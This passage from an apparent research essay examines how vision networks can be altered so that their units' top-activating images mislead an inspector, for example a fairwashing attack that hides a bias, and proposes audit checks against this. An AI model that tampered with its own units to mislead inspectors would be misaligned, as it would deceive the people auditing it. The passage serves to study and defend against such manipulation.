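A second theorem shows that the user can't even reliably predict whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true for convex functions, and for linear functions with more than one input. For example, $0.9a+0.1b$ and $0.1a+0.9b$, where $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, both have their minimum when $a$ and $b$ are 0 and their maximum when both are 1. But if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The extremes are enough only under very strong assumptions, such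 as that the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input. If there is a known limit on how steep the function can be, the user can tell which extreme is closer only if that limit is low.

These results apply only indirectly to top-activating images. The theorems concern the true extremes over all possible inputs, including meaningless noise, whereas a top-k list contains several photographs from one dataset. The theorems also describe the worst case. They prove that the user's predictions would fail for some function with the same extremes, but not that trained units are usually like that function. Borowski and colleagues' participants did far better than chance, so trained units are often more predictable than the theorems guarantee. But their task used photographs from near the two ends of the ranking, and an inspector can't assume that a deliberately altered network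 behaves typically.

On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. In the paper, they add that the method isn't reliable for an auditor who did not train the network. They wrote this mainly about synthetic images, but the advice is also sensible for photographs. A list of domes gives the inspector a good hypothesis, and the next step is to test it on images outside the list.

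### The unit's role in the rest of the network

A unit's list shows what activates the unit, and its role is what the later layers do with that activation. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same distinction, defining a unit's explanation as an approximation of the function from input to activation and setting aside explanations of its effect on the output. Two networks could have identical dome channels with identical lists, but the channels would have different roles if the next layer used one to recognise mosques and multiplied the other by zero. The attacks did nearly the reverse, changing the lists a great deal while hardly changing the network's classifications.

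A list of top-activating images does not determine a unit's role in the rest of the network, and this weaker claim holds even if every altered list correctly shows its unit's new maxima. An inspector therefore can't conclude that a network has no objectionable preference just because no unit's images show one. In the fairwashing attack, the lists became more balanced, but the network's recognition rates for baseball players still differed greatly between the two groups.

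It is still unknown whether individual channels kept their roles. An experiment could test this by removing the same channel from the original and the altered network and comparing which classes suffer. For each class $c$, one could compute

$$r_c = \overline{\log p_c(x) - \log p_c^{(-j)}(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, $p_c^{(-j)}(x)$ is that probability with channel $j$ set to zero, and the bar denotes the average over images of class $c$. This gives 1,000 numbers for each network, and their correlation would show how much of the channel's role survived. Rescaling the channel would not affect the result as long as the next layer compensated.

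For channel 2, whose images changed from mosques and a teapot to binoculars and a soap dispenser, the possible results include these:

| Classes that lose most without the channel | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mosques and stupas in both networks | The channel kept its role, and the new list hides it |
| Mosques in the original, binoculars in the altered network | The role changed, and the new list reflects the change |
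| Mosques in the original, hardly any class in the altered network | Other channels took over the role, or the later layers no longer need it |

Changes in probability are better than changes in accuracy here because a single channel has a small effect. Masking channel 0 of the original network lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 of the 50,000 validation images. This averages one image for every ten classes, which is too few to show which classes depend on the channel. Nanfack and colleagues report only this overall figure. In the follow-up, they plot the loss of accuracy for each class after ProxPulse, but they don't remove a channel, so the plot doesn't show what any one channel contributes.

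An inspector who has only the altered network can still run half of this experiment by removing each channel and comparing the classes that suffer most with the channel's list of top images. If the images show binoculars but removing the channel mainly reduces accuracy on mosques, the list has missed something important. Testing all 256 channels of Conv5 on the validation set takes 12.8 million evaluations, equivalent to ten passes through the training images, though only the layers after Conv5 need to run again each time. The test can underestimate a channel's importance when other channels duplicate its work. Mismatches might also be common in networks that nobody has tampered with, so an inspector would first need to measure the rate of false alarms on ordinary networks.

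### Looking beyond the top of the ranking

The easiest check is to look at images from the whole range of activations. Making the top-k list already requires computing all the activations, so the only extra work is looking at more images. Viewing ten images from each of ten bands of the ranking would mean 100 images per channel, or 25,600 for Conv5. In a channel like 43, this might show that goldfish are common only near the top and that the rest of the ranking follows an older pattern.

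To see why the extra images matter, suppose the inspector ranks the 50,000 validation images, 50 of which show goldfish. An altered channel responds strongly to all 50 goldfish images and to 450 pictures of dogs. The inspector wants to test whether "goldfish" describes the channel.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten that show goldfish | 10/10 | 1.0 |
| Share of all goldfish that activate the channel strongly | 50/50 | 1.0 |
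| Share of strongly activating images that show goldfish | 50/500 | 0.1 |
| Images with both properties divided by images with either | 50/500 | 0.1 |

The first two measures make "goldfish" look like a perfect description, although only a tenth of the images that strongly activate the channel show goldfish. The last measure, intersection over union (IoU), is high only if most images that strongly activate the channel show goldfish and most goldfish images strongly activate it.

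Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures of this kind more systematically. They made the correct concept for a unit too narrow by randomly deleting half of its labels, or too broad by adding false labels until it had twice as many. A useful score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

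Recall, which judges a description only by a unit's strongest images, failed completely when the concept was too broad, because its score fell for 0% of the units. For example, if a unit that responds only to pets is called an animal detector, all the pictures in the list show animals, so nothing in the list contradicts the description. Pearson correlation, IoU and three other measures passed both tests.

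Adding a few random images to the strongest ones, a common compromise, did not solve the problem. With 25 of the strongest images and 25 random ones, the Pearson correlation detected the added labels for about 60% of real units, compared with almost 100% for a uniform sample. In the goldfish example, 25 random images would include an average of 0.25 images from the 500 that activate the channel strongly, so an inspector would be unlikely to see the dogs.

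Oikarinen and colleagues' main experiments used ordinary networks, not ones attacked to change their top-activating images. Nanfack and colleagues calculated τ over many images for the attacked networks but displayed only those at the top. So it is unclear how easily an inspector would recognise a tampered channel from the middle of its ranking. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's harder task showed that the middle can be hard to interpret even in an unaltered network.

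### Ranking other photographs

An inspector can also rank photographs that the network's creator has never seen. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on data that wasn't used to produce it, even when nobody has tampered with the network. The check requires collecting new images and running each one through the network once. It would expose an attack that changed the network's response only to particular training photographs.

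The closest test so far is the ranking of the ImageNet validation images in the preprint by Nanfack and colleagues. The effect of the push-up attack largely persisted in that ranking, while the effect of the push-down attack persisted less fully. Photographs from another source would be a stronger test.

The inspector could also remove some classes from the probe set. If every channel in a layer seems to detect goldfish, removing all the fish would bring other images to the top. These might resemble the original top images, especially in channels where the ranking mostly stayed the same. But removing the fish may not recover the old list, because images that share traits with goldfish also rose in the ranking.

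### Comparing the network with an earlier copy

A trusted copy of the original network makes tampering much easier to detect. The inspector can compare the weights to see whether any have changed, then compare each unit's image rankings in the two networks to see which units were affected. This takes little more computation than ranking the images twice. The main difficulty is getting a copy that the inspector can trust.

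The published experiments have in effect already tested this check, since τ, CLIP-δ and the comparison of top images all use the original network. τ clearly distinguished the attacked networks from the one fine-tuned without an attack. An inspector would also need to know how much an ordinary update with new photographs lowers τ. Without that figure, the inspector could conclude from a low value that the unit has changed, but not that anyone meant to deceive.

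A regulator could require developers to deposit copies of a network during training. This would help against a developer who trains a network normally and then alters it before the inspection, but less against one who included an attack loss before depositing the first copy.

### Testing units with labelled images

An inspector who suspects that a unit responds to a particular concept can test this directly by comparing the unit's activations on images with and without that concept. This test doesn't depend on the top-activating images. ImageNet already provides labels for concepts that match its classes, such as mosques or goldfish. For other concepts, the inspector has to think of the concept first, and then people or another model must label the images.

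Oikarinen and colleagues warn that testing a description on generated images of the concept favours descriptions that are too narrow. The inspector knows that the generated images show goldfish, but usually doesn't have complete labels for the other images. In the invented example above, every generated goldfish might activate the channel strongly and seem to confirm the description, while the inspector would miss the 450 dogs. For a fair test, the inspector also has to take a representative sample of other images and check what the strongly activating ones show.

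The top-image attacks have been tested this way once, in the fairwashing experiment by Nanfack and colleagues. A regulator who had the same gender labels and tested only the 200 targeted units would have found them less biased than before. But the regulator could instead use the labels to test the network's outputs, which still had a large gap for baseball players.
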